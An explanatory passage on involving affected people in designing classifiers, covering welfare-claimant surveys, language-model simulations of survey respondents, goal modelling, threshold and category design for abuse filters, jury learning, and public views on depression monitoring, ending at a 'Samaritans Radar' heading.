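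The second survey had 1,462 British participants, 48% of whom received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. In this survey, public servants took four weeks, and the program was up to three weeks faster but had up to 20% more wrongful refusals. This time Dong and colleagues paid participants an extra 3 pence for each guess within 5 points of the other group's average.

On average, the Americans accepted an extra 2.4 percentage points of wrongful refusals for each week saved, and the British accepted an extra 5. But claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the program decide, and non-claimants underestimated the difference.

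| Average difference on the 100-point scale | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants' ratings of AI, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 lower | 5.7 lower |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 too high | 4.2 too high |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 too low | 0.9 too low (not statistically significant) |

Judging by these figures, non-claimants mostly assumed that claimants felt as they did. In the UK, they guessed that claimants' ratings were about 1.5 points below their own, when the real gap was 5.7 points. In the US, they guessed that claimants were very slightly keener on AI than non-claimants were.

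The effects are modest. A builder who relied on the guesses of British non-claimants would be wrong by about 4 points in 100. The payments for accuracy were also small. American claimants made much the same mistake in reverse, so only the British survey clearly shows that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand claimants.

The wording of the American survey may also explain the gap between the groups. Participants in the claimant's position read "You are applying for a social benefit", while those in the non-claimant's position read that someone else in their city was applying. People may be more cautious about their own application than about a stranger's. But this can't explain the non-claimants' wrong guesses, because when guessing the claimants' answers, they read the same words as the claimants.

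Relevant experience may not help people guess what claimants want. Dong and colleagues asked British non-claimants whether they had claimed other benefits, knew any claimants or expected to claim in future, and found no credible evidence that any of these made their guesses more accurate. A team that includes a former claimant therefore can't assume that she knows what present claimants want. The survey didn't test caseworkers, who deal with many claimants every day.

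An opinion poll of the whole population would have a similar problem. Claimants made up 21% of the Americans who answered for themselves, so the overall average was only about 1 point below the non-claimants' average but nearly 5 points above the claimants'.

In the third survey, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs that differed in speed and accuracy. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and accuracy about 9% less weight. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both, while claimants underestimated how much non-claimants cared about accuracy.

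Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about something else that non-claimants don't recognise. In the British survey, participants slightly preferred a public servant even to an equally accurate and fast program, giving an average rating of 45.4. Telling them that a claimant could appeal to a human made no significant difference. But the surveys covered few features, so they can't show what else claimants want.

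### Simulating people with a language model

A language model can also do the imagining. Given a description of a person, such as an unemployed woman in her thirties, it produces the answers she might give to a survey. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants in this way, three of them commercial products. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale, and eight mentioned cost. Eight were intended to make data more diverse by simulating groups such as women or racial minorities, and six were intended to protect people from harmful research.

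When early language models were asked to answer as members of a group, they often answered as outsiders imitating that group would. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people of 16 identities. Asked for a visually impaired person's views on immigration, GPT-4 produced an answer about being unable to see crowds at the border. The researchers attribute this to the fact that online text rarely identifies its author's group, so text that mentions blind people may well come from sighted people. The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members. But the researchers didn't find the outsider effect when the task was judging whether comments were toxic, where identity made little difference to the answers.

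Newer models have some of the same faults. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models with a simple table that gives the most common answer among real people of the same age, sex, education and so on. None of the models predicted individuals better than the table did. They also exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explain only about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained about 67% in one model's answers. Larger models did not exaggerate less.

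*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, a 2026 study, reports a more favourable result. Its simulation got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. The two findings are compatible, because a model can correctly predict which group trusts banks more and still exaggerate the difference. A builder might need only the direction of a difference to decide whether to consult claimants separately, but would need its size to choose a threshold.

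Simulations improve a great deal when they draw on people's own words. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to other questions.

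| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing the commonest answer every time | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from interviews and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The improvement came from asking people questions first. Even a random fifth of each interview raised accuracy to 67.1%. This kind of simulation reuses what people have said, so it could save claimants from a new interview whenever the office changes its software. But a person's account of her life may not mention the software, and the model's prediction of what she thinks of it would then be a guess.

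A simulation can also get the totals right and still leave out some kinds of people. Suppose it correctly predicts that half of claimants want faster decisions and half distrust software. It might still contain nobody who wants faster decisions and also distrusts software, though many real claimants do. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for gaps like this in two American surveys. They compared each real person's answers to as many as 100 questions with those of the most similar simulated person. All six models they tested left some real people without a close match, and no setting they tried did as well as a statistical model fitted to the real answers. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) likewise reports poor results for rare and idiosyncratic answers, which matter most for studying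 minority opinions.

The errors can favour the institution that runs the classifier. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with people on 25 questions about what counts as reasonable in law. The models generally tracked human judgements but were more favourable to governments and corporations. They also agreed more with white, male, older and more educated respondents. If simulated claimants leaned the same way, a government that consulted them about its software would get misleadingly favourable answers.

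Agnew and colleagues think better models might overcome the practical problems, but their deeper objection is that a simulated participant has no power. A real claimant can withdraw from a study, refuse to hand over data or tell a journalist what the office is planning. A perfect simulation could in principle satisfy any duty builders have to consider claimants carefully, but not a duty to give them a say. Agnew and colleagues accept that some communities may not want to participate, but say builders should ask them.

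*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) proposes a compromise in which affected communities would help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure before anyone built the simulation. They would then receive the results in plain language and could formally contest how policymakers interpreted them. This would make simulation more trustworthy, but it would remove much of the saving that made it attractive.

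### The case against relying on statements

The welfare surveys treat claimants' answers as the truth about what they want. There are several reasons to doubt that people's statements are that reliable.

People often lower their aims to fit their circumstances. Philosophers call these lowered aims adaptive preferences, and usually illustrate them with Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A claimant whom the office has refused several times might say she only wants a letter she can understand. A builder who took this at face value would rewrite the letters without addressing the refusals.

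People may also know little about the system, and a claimant can't object to a score she has never heard of. If she does know about it, she may prefer a human because she overestimates how fair staff are. Dong and colleagues point out that public servants can discriminate too. Her preference is therefore poor evidence that a human would treat her better, even though it is good evidence of what she wants.

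Small differences in wording can change what a question means. Suppose staff wrongly refuse 30 of every 100 eligible applicants. A program that makes "5% more" wrongful refusals could wrongly refuse 31.5 or 35 of every 100, depending on whether the 5% is a share of the existing mistakes or of all eligible applicants. A claimant might accept the lower rate but not the higher one.

Answers also change when the wording stays the same. When participants in Park and colleagues' study retook the same survey two weeks later, they answered about one question in five differently. Some people change their minds while they are being asked. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) describes a project in which people compared pairs of cases to show how a system should allocate resources. Someone might begin by caring only about resources near her own home, then start to wonder whether poverty and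 income should count too. By the end, many participants had very different priorities, so a system based only on their first answers would have been different.

Finally, a menu can leave out what people want. San Francisco's families could rank the existing schools, but they couldn't use the ranking to ask for a better one nearby or to explain their order. Robertson and Salehi found that ranking favoured families who had time to tour schools and already liked some of the options. Many parents struggled to make their lists and then firmly defended them as the best reflection of their child's interests. Stating a preference may therefore make people more attached to it.

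### Replies, and the case for education

Inferring goals from behaviour doesn't avoid the problem of adaptive preferences, because the claimant who has stopped hoping for a fair decision may also stop appealing. If builders instead imagine higher aims for her, they can dismiss any modest request as adaptive and replace it with whatever suits them. It would be safer to respond to a modest request by asking more, such as what she would want if the office could work differently.

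San Francisco also shows that people with poor options don't always lower their aims. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council criticised the system for sending underserved students out of their own communities to find good schools. It called for high-quality programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, and for protected access to them for local students. Such a group can probably speak for parents who are still fighting, but less well for parents who have given up and don't attend meetings.

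Schnoebelen proposes that builders remedy ignorance by educating affected communities so that they can express their goals. In the welfare surveys, after reading a few short cards, participants favoured the program more when it was faster and less when it made more mistakes. This suggests that they had understood the trade-off, and that such education needn't take long.

But whoever educates participants chooses what to explain. A lender could describe how quickly its program approves loans without mentioning that it marks down some dialects, and would get friendlier answers as a result. A consumer group could prepare the material instead, or at least check it. Education also takes participants' time, which is one of Himmelreich's complaints about participation in general.

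It can be hard to tell whether people have learned something or followed a hint. In the resource allocation project, showing participants each area's poverty rate gave them useful information, but it also implied that they ought to care about poverty. A builder could show different facts to different groups and see whether the groups' priorities still agree. If they don't, she should report that with the results.

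### Why goals are more useful than preferences

When people state goals instead of preferences between options, it matters less if they know little about classifiers or are offered few options. A borrower can say she wants a car without learning how a classifier works, but to choose usefully between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, she would need to learn something first. Her goal can also be used to judge options she wasn't shown, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

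Robertson and Salehi suggest that families could weight features such as language programmes or distance from home, instead of ranking schools. For example, a mother might give teaching a weight of 40% and ease of travel 60%, with each school scored out of 10 on both.

| School | Teaching | Travel | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby | 4 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Distant | 9 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Distant, with a school bus | 9 | 8 | 8.4 |

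Her ranking would show only that she prefers the nearby school. Her weights would also show that a bus would change her mind, although no option on the list included one. But the weights cover only the two features that someone chose. If her main worry is racism in the classroom, which the Advisory Council has said African American students face even in diverse classes, neither the ranking nor the weights would reveal it. Robertson and Salehi therefore want communities to discuss which features to include.

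An open-ended question about goals could lead to designs that the welfare surveys don't offer. Suppose a claimant says that she needs to pay her rent on the first of the month and is afraid of a wrongful refusal. The surveys would ask her to choose between a slow human and a fast but less accurate program. Her goals suggest a different design, in which the program can approve clear cases immediately but must pass all the others to a member of staff. She would get her money sooner if her case is clear, and only a member of staff could refuse her. The office might object that the program would sometimes approve people who aren't eligible.

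If too many applications go to staff, some claimants will wait longer than they do now, so the builder has to decide how long a delay is worth accepting to prevent one wrongful refusal. A claimant's stated goal, such as "I need to pay my rent", doesn't answer that. The builder would still have to ask claimants about specific trade-offs, as Dong and colleagues did.

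## How can a stated goal be built into a text classifier?

Suppose a gay man tells the builders of a forum, "I want to joke with my friends in our own words without losing my account." Those words include a slur that he and his friends use as a greeting. A woman on the same forum says, "I want to write about politics without getting threats afterwards." A programmer could not enter either goal into a classifier as stated.

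A builder can act on a stated goal by changing what the classifier predicts, how the categories are defined, whose judgements supply the labels, the threshold for flagging a post, or what happens to a flagged post. These changes can take anywhere from minutes to months, so it helps to work out which ones the goal requires.

### Breaking a goal into parts

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system should do. In goal modelling, one of its methods, the builder starts with a broad goal and asks how the system could achieve it. Each answer is a sub-goal, and the builder asks the same question about each sub-goal until a single party can take responsibility for it.

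KAOS, a formal version of the method, distinguishes sub-goals that are all necessary from sub-goals that are alternatives. A program, a person or a device can be responsible for a sub-goal. A sub-goal given to software becomes a requirement, while one given to a person is an assumption, because the builder relies on the person to meet it but can't program them. Builders also look for obstacles, which are conditions that would prevent a sub-goal from being met.

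The man's goal might break down as follows.

| Sub-goal | Obstacle | Responsible party | What the builder changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly uses of the word don't count as abuse | The text may not show who is talking to whom | Classifier | Category definition and labels |
| Doubtful posts stay up | Some of them are threats | Site software | Threshold |
| Nobody loses an account because of a score alone | Moderators have little time | Site software | Action |
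| Someone who knows the word handles appeals | Most moderators have never heard it used as a greeting | Moderator | Appeal process |

Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems*, describe using KAOS to design a system that would help a British law enforcement agency identify suspects in online child sexual abuse cases from chat logs and forum posts. They interviewed 11 investigators about their current work and what they would want from a new tool, and senior managers helped rank the resulting goals.

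Two researchers separately extracted more goals from the interview notes. They agreed on 429 and had to discuss another 474. Removing duplicates left 557 goals, of which 58 concerned qualities of the system and 499 concerned what it should do. The team treated 203 of the 499 as assumptions about people and their surroundings, and judged 30 of the other 296 to be software requirements within the project's scope. It assigned 15 of these requirements to machine learning, 13 to ordinary software and 2 to investigators.

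Some goals were too vague to use. For example, investigators wanted to prevent "high harm" but meant different things by it. Other goals failed because the team had no labelled examples of what they referred to. In those cases, the team could add labels, ask for more data, give the task to a person or drop the goal. The forum's builders could also lack data. If nobody has collected friendly uses of the slur, a classifier can't learn to recognise them, however clearly the man has explained himself.

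Alrajeh and colleagues also set numerical targets for the goals they gave to machine learning. For example, they might require a precision of at least 0.75 (three quarters of the flags are right) and a recall of at least 0.85 (the model finds 85% of what it should). They prioritized recall because they considered a missed case riskier than a false alarm. One model, trained on just 72 positive examples, found every case in its test, but only 62% of its flags were right. With a different kind of model trained on the same examples, 83% of the flags were right.

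All these goals came from investigators and their managers. A man the system wrongly flagged might have put precision first. Goal modelling can turn what people say into requirements, but it doesn't show a builder that the interviews left out a whole group.

### Setting the threshold

Of all the changes, moving the threshold is the quickest. Suppose the classifier gives each post a probability p of being abusive. Let c_false be the cost of flagging an acceptable post and c_miss the cost of missing an abusive one. Flagging the post then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_false, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × c_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

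p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the costs, so costs of 1 and 9 give the same threshold as costs of 10 and 90.

Suppose the forum receives 1,000 posts, and the scores are accurate.

| Score | Posts | Abusive | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 0.05 | 700 | 35 | 665 |

The builder talks to targets of abuse and decides that a missed threat is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Giving a missed threat a weight of 9 and a false alarm a weight of 1 sets the threshold at 0.1. Then the builder talks to authors, who explain that the forum deletes flagged posts and bans people after three flags. The builder raises the weight of a false alarm to 9, and the threshold rises to 0.5.

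| | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 300 | 100 |
| Wrongly flagged | 160 | 20 |
| Abusive posts missed | 35 | 95 |

The change saves 140 acceptable posts but misses 60 more abusive ones, which affect the people they target. The formula doesn't determine whether the authors' 9 or the targets' 9 is fair.

A smaller concession to the authors would not have changed which posts were flagged. If the builder had raised the weight of a false alarm from 1 to 3, the threshold would have risen to 0.25, but the classifier would still have flagged the same 300 posts, because none of them scores between 0.1 and 0.25. The weight has to reach about 3.9 before the classifier flags fewer posts. Authors who hear that the builder has tripled the weight of their complaint should therefore ask how many fewer posts are flagged as a result.

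The formula also requires scores that are real probabilities, so that about 80 of every 100 posts scoring 0.8 are abusive. Hartmann and colleagues say Perspective's scores cannot be read this way. A builder can check by having people label a sample of posts at each score, then correct the scores before applying the formula.

### Limiting the action

The forum users gave false alarms a heavy weight because a flag could make them lose a post or an account. If the forum took milder action on doubtful posts, false alarms would do less harm, and a low threshold for flagging might suit these users too.

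Suppose the forum hides posts that score above 0.5 and leaves up those that score between 0.1 and 0.5 until a moderator reads them. The software hides 100 posts, 20 of them wrongly. The moderator reads 200 and, if she makes no mistakes, removes the 60 that are abusive. The forum then misses 35 abusive posts, as with the low threshold, and wrongly hides 20 posts, as with the high one.

This improvement burdens other people. At a minute per post, the moderator spends more than three hours reading, and 60 of the posts are abusive. A woman may also see a threat before the moderator reviews it. If the moderator misjudges one post in ten, the moderator leaves up 6 abusive posts and removes 14 acceptable ones, so the forum has 41 misses and 34 wrongful removals in total. Both authors and targets would probably still prefer this to a single threshold.

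Appeals could help the 20 authors whose posts the software hid by mistake. But if half of them appeal and the moderator gets nine appeals in ten right, only 9 posts come back. The result also depends on what the moderator knows. A moderator who sees the greeting only as a slur will confirm the flag on the man's post.

The investigators in Alrajeh and colleagues' study asked for the system to justify its outputs to help with this kind of review, and one suggested a confidence score with a summary report. A moderator who can see that the classifier reacted to a single word is more likely to notice its mistake.

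### Changing the definition

Suppose 40 of the posts labelled abusive are friendly uses of the reclaimed slur, and all 40 are among the 100 posts scoring 0.8. Flagging them is correct under the forum's definition, so the table above shows 20 wrong flags at the higher threshold. The people who wrote those 40 posts, and their friends, would count 60.

No threshold can fix this, because the friendly posts have the same score as the hostile ones. A threshold above 0.8 would let through all 40 friendly posts, but also the 40 abusive ones, so the filter would flag nothing. Training on more posts labelled in the same way would only reinforce the error. Appeals would also fail if moderators had to apply the official definition.

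The forum has to change what it counts as abuse. It could count a slur as abusive when the writer aims it at someone, and as acceptable when people in the group use it among themselves. People would then relabel the 40 posts, leaving 135 of the 1,000 posts labeled abusive, and the builder would retrain the classifier.

Research on dialect shows that a definition that looks neutral can easily go wrong. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) summarises several studies. In a 2019 study, people were less likely to call a text in African-American English offensive if they knew that it was in that dialect or that its author was probably Black. Adding a sentence of background to the labelling instructions can therefore change the labels, and so change the classifier trained on them. In another study, experts who knew how a community used language made better-informed judgements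 of gang-related tweets than labellers without that knowledge. In a 2016 study, less experienced labellers were more likely to call something hate speech.

These results are several years old, but Hartmann and colleagues were still criticising Perspective's errors on African-American English in 2026. Its errors on drag queens' tweets are what you would expect from a classifier that reacts to certain words no matter who uses them. None of these findings gives the error rate of whatever replaces Perspective on a particular site, so a builder has to measure that on posts from the people concerned.

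### Designing categories with activists

Activists and researchers have worked together to define a difficult category, feminicide, which is the gender-related killing of women. Official figures are often poor, so activist groups across the Americas keep their own records, mostly by searching the news. The work is slow, and reading about violent deaths every day is distressing. Harini Suresh and colleagues, in *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (2022), describe designing datasets and models with such groups. The collaborators questioned who should count as a victim while they collected and labelled articles, and they looked for new examples of the kinds the model handled poorly.

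*News as Data for Activists*, by Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, describes the resulting alerts. Each group chooses keywords, a region and a language. Every day the software collects matching news stories, and a classifier scores each one for relevance. The software drops stories that score below a threshold, normally 0.75. It then sorts the rest by event, because activists said reading many articles about the same killing was exhausting, and emails the group a list. For one American group, the keywords matched about 15,000 stories a day and the classifier kept just under 1% of them.

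The first general model didn't suit everyone. *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) reports on an eight-week pilot in 2021 with seven groups. The model had found 93% of relevant articles in a small test. Each week the groups rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the tools had made their work easier or less taxing.

| What the group tracked | Average rating |
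|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls | 2.55 |
| Black women killed in incidents involving police officers | 2.75 |
| Feminicides of Black women | 2.83 |
| All feminicides in an area (four groups) | 3.86 |

Some groups that tracked killings of Black or Indigenous women sometimes received no relevant articles, while others had to sort through many irrelevant ones. Dogan suggests that the training articles may have included too few of these killings. The news also covers these deaths less and describes them differently.

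The team responded by building separate models. For example, to find women killed by police, one model picks out stories about police violence, and another, trained only on such stories, picks out the feminicides among them. In early tests, Bhargava and colleagues found that a much higher share of these models' results were relevant. But a better definition can't recover a killing that no newspaper reported, or a victim's race if the article omits it. Dogan concludes that participation can't fully prevent such failures.

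This classifier sorts news stories, and its users are the activists who helped design it. Its history is still relevant to the forum, because the general category seemed adequate until particular groups tried to use it. Similarly, the forum's builders might learn only from gay members that "slur" covers two different things.

According to Ars Electronica, the project has since worked with five human rights organisations in Brazil and begun a similar process with a group in Kenya. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, describe workshops in which journalists and activists labelled news coverage of gender-related violence together, working in several languages. Labellers usually work alone from instructions someone else wrote, but these participants could discuss the labels. They still couldn't consider everything relevant to every article, so the team had to limit how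 much context the labels would reflect and aim for what it calls a "tactical consensus". A forum would need something similar, since its gay members may not all agree about the greeting.

### Writing the definition in plain language

With a classifier that reads written instructions, such as Llama Guard, the forum could write its new definition down instead of relabelling thousands of posts. OpenAI released another classifier of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, and anyone can download it. The forum's policy could include a passage like this:

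> A slur is abuse if the writer uses it to insult or threaten someone, but not if the writer uses it to greet a friend who uses it the same way. If the conversation doesn't show which the writer meant, the post should go to a moderator.

The man could write this policy himself. His last sentence limits the action, which a conventional classifier would leave to other software. The builder could run the new policy on old posts, show him the results and let him revise the wording.

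They would still need labelled posts to check whether the new policy worked, because a policy that reads well can fail in ways that only such a test reveals. Suppose gay members label 100 posts that contain the slur: 40 friendly and 60 hostile. The classifier flags all 100 under the old policy, while under the new one it lets through 34 of the friendly posts, but also 5 hostile ones whose writers had added a smile. The members can then decide whether to change the wording, and the people who received those five posts should have a chance to comment too.

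The classifier also needs context, because the words alone may not show whether the man and the person he greets are friends, or whether either is gay. The forum could give the classifier their profiles, but then people would have to reveal their sexuality to avoid being flagged. Fleisig and colleagues warn that where a group faces serious persecution, its members may not be safe identifying themselves, even to label data. Earlier messages between the two men would be a less intrusive clue, if the forum could use them without reading private conversations.

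Easy editing also has a drawback, since a manager tired of complaints from advertisers could undo the man's change just as quickly. If the forum kept no record of its policies, the man might never find out.

### Choosing whose judgements count

People will disagree about particular posts however good the definition is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the builder openly choose whose judgements the classifier will follow, instead of letting the majority label settle these disputes.

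Gordon and colleagues used the ratings collected for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. More than 17,000 people had rated 107,620 comments, with five people rating each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each of these people would rate a comment that none of them had seen. The model works much like a film recommendation service, and it bases its predictions on the comment's text, the person's earlier ratings and the groups the person belongs to.

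The builder then describes a jury, usually with 12 seats. She might reserve six seats for women, or four for gay people when a post is about them. The program fills each seat with a random person from the dataset who fits the seat's description, predicts how each juror would rate the comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up, 100 in the main test, and takes the median of their averages. A comment counts as toxic if the median is at least 1.

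Suppose the model predicts that straight jurors will rate a comment 0.4 and gay jurors will rate it 1.4. A jury with six of each gives an average of 0.9, so the comment stays up. Replacing one straight juror with a gay one raises the average to 0.98, which still isn't enough to remove it. Replacing two raises it to 1.07, and the comment counts as toxic. Gordon and colleagues' program can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision. A commenter whose post came down could then learn, for example, that replacing two jurors would have kept it up.

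The predictions were far from perfect, but they missed people's real ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. For Black raters, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only people's groups, and not their individual histories, had an error of 0.81, so members of the same group clearly differed from one another.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design a jury for an imaginary platform, and received 16 usable responses. The share of non-white members in the moderators' juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters, which was 74% white. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46% of the time about the comments whose classification was reversed, compared with 37% for the others.

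A jury that includes gay members might correctly find the greeting with the reclaimed slur harmless. But the jurors would be Americans who once rated some comments for a study. They may never have used the word as the man and his friends do. They don't know they are on his jury, and they can't discuss the case or change their minds. Gordon and colleagues also accept that a builder who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform could blame its own policies on the jury. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up so people can object to it.

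Fleisig and colleagues automated the choice of jurors. One part of their system predicts which group a comment might harm, and another predicts how individual raters from that group would score it. On average, these predictions missed the group's real average rating by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model trained only on all raters' average scores. The system also predicts how much the group's members will disagree, so a builder doesn't have to treat them as having a single opinion.

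The model is weakest at identifying which groups a comment targets. In a check on 100 comments, it identified exactly the right groups for 58% and was at least partly right for 81%. If it wrongly treats a friendly greeting as an insult to some other group, it will predict the wrong people's reactions. Fleisig and colleagues therefore suggest using it to find comments on which a targeted group probably disagrees with the majority, and sending those to human moderators or members of the group. They say such modelling is no substitute for properly including minorities when collecting data.

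A system like this may also require raters to give up some privacy. Fleisig and colleagues found that three facts about a rater were almost as useful as a full demographic profile: race, whether they thought toxic posts were a problem, and which kinds of social media they used. A builder might therefore avoid asking raters about their sexuality. But in the case of the greeting, the builder would need to know raters' sexuality to put the right people on the jury.

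### Changing the target

So far the forum's classifier has only predicted whether a post is abusive. The woman who wants to write about politics may instead need it to predict which posts moderators should read first. If they can read only 50 posts an hour, she would like them to start with threats against a particular person. Ranking posts by probability of abuse might put a hundred obvious but trivial insults ahead of those threats.

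The forum could ask people to help decide which posts are most urgent. *WeBuildAI*, a 2019 project by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, offers a way to do that, although it dealt with food and not text. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff had been choosing the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations.

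Lee and colleagues wanted staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to decide how the charity should balance short journeys against need. They used eight factors, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since an organisation's last donation. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get the food. From these choices, a program learned how much weight the participant gave each factor, represented by a list of weights β. It scored a possible recipient x by multiplying each factor by its weight and adding up the results:

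μ(x) = βᵀx

Many participants also wrote their own scoring rules. The 15 who finished every stage compared their rules with the learned model on new cases and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their rules. One man preferred his rules even though they predicted only 76% of his new choices and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

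The method could also change what people appeared to want. One member of staff thought about daily operations and favoured short journeys when she compared pairs, but favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules. She eventually chose the model learned from her comparisons. A builder who had used only one of these methods could have recorded a different goal for her depending on which one it was.

Lee and colleagues combined the models using the Borda rule. Each model ranks all the options. With three options, the first gets 2 points, the second 1 and the third 0, and the option with the highest total wins. On the forum, an author's model might rank three posts A, B, C in order of urgency, while a target's model ranks them B, C, A. Post A gets 2 points, B gets 3 and C gets 1, so the moderator reads B first.

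The participants weighted the groups' votes unequally, on average giving staff 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The weights matter more for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to remove a post, because with two options the Borda rule becomes a simple weighted majority. A forum that copied these weights would give its own employees close to full control if each group voted as a bloc, because employees could win with the support of any one other group and would lose only if all three opposed them.

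Lee and colleagues tested the result on records of 1,760 past donations.

| | Staff decisions | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median journey | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more widely without lengthening the journeys. This result came from a simulation, so it doesn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips. The staff were also choosing under pressure, sometimes handling more than 100 donations a day, so a simpler algorithm might also have made better choices than they did. In the working design, a staff member still makes the final choice from 12 recommendations, and nearly all the participants approved of that.

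The people who eat the food took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally didn't know where the food came from and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. A forum can make the same mistake by asking its moderators what targets of abuse want.

WeBuildAI also had the limit that Robertson and Salehi found in San Francisco's school rankings. Its questions gave people no way to say they wanted more food in poor neighbourhoods. Similarly, a vote on which posts moderators should read first can't add moderators, which may be what the woman on the forum would ask for if she could.

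*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the voting method for AI systems assembled from many contributors' models, with each model ranking the options on its contributor's behalf. The paper also suggests giving more weight in decisions to those who contribute more. That could suit a group of developers, but on an abuse filter it would favour people with models to offer over people who receive threats. The researchers ran their test systems themselves and didn't try any form of collective control.

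## What have people asked for when they were consulted?

People's requests about a classifier fall into roughly four groups. Some want the classifier to work differently, for example by ignoring their postcode. Some want changes to the process around it, such as a notice that it exists, a way to appeal or a human to talk to. Some want a different tool, and others want no tool at all. Builders can most easily act on requests to adjust a classifier they already plan to run, so they may be tempted to ask only about those.

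### Looking for depression in people's posts

Software can look for signs of depression in what people write online. A health agency might use the results to estimate how common depression is in a city, while a charity might use them to find individuals who need help.

For *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring*, Mikal, Hurst and Conway (2016) discussed both uses in five two-hour focus groups with 26 Twitter users in the western United States. Sixteen of the participants had a diagnosis of depression.

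Most participants accepted the citywide estimate. They thought of tweets as public, and one woman compared the monitoring to fluoride in drinking water, which people can't avoid but which does more good than harm. They usually supported it on the condition that nobody could pick out individuals from the results. Two participants called even citywide monitoring of depression "creepy". When the researchers explored this reaction, the worries were mostly about individuals. One woman said a message telling her she seemed low might make her feel lower.

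To estimate how many people are depressed, the software still has to score individual tweets, so these participants were asking for limits on what happens to the scores rather than changes to the classifier itself. They also wanted Twitter to tell people plainly, when they open an account, that others may collect and analyse their tweets. They didn't think a clause in the terms and conditions was enough, because nobody reads those.

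The second group suggested a different tool, in which a psychiatrist could use the software, with a patient's consent, to follow the patient's mood between appointments. Mikal and Hurst's team put this idea to the remaining three groups, made up of people with a diagnosis, and most of them liked it. One man said he was bad at telling his doctor how he had been. Singling out a patient was acceptable if the patient had agreed and the result went to someone already treating them.

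Participants also knew things that would help someone building a classifier. Several said they go quiet when they are depressed, so a classifier that reads only posts would miss them at their worst. But some had mistaken ideas about Twitter. One man wasn't worried about his old tweets because the site wouldn't let people scroll back that far, although software can retrieve them. His lack of concern is weak evidence that he would accept the monitoring if he understood it.

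In *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019) asked people about finding individuals through their posts. In their example, software would analyse Facebook posts so that mental health charities could advertise to people who seemed depressed. Of the 183 UK respondents to the online survey, 114 had once had symptoms bad enough to make them think about seeking help. For the final questions, respondents were told to suppose that the technique worked well.

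| Statement | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| I support the idea in general | 60.0% (96 of 160) |
| I would consent to the analysis of my own posts | 43.9% (69 of 157) |
| I would be comfortable with it without my explicit consent | 15.3% (24 of 157) |

At least 27 people supported the software without saying they would let it read their own posts. A charity that had asked only the general question would have thought that a majority supported the software. People with a history of depression, whom the advertisements are meant to reach, were less willing to consent than others (41% versus 53%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

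Respondents feared that someone would sell or steal the results, and that these might then affect their insurance or credit rating. They were less comfortable with a person analysing their posts than with a computer doing it, averaging 2.25 and 2.68 respectively on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. People who want a human to hear their appeal may still not want a human to read their posts.

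### Samaritans Radar

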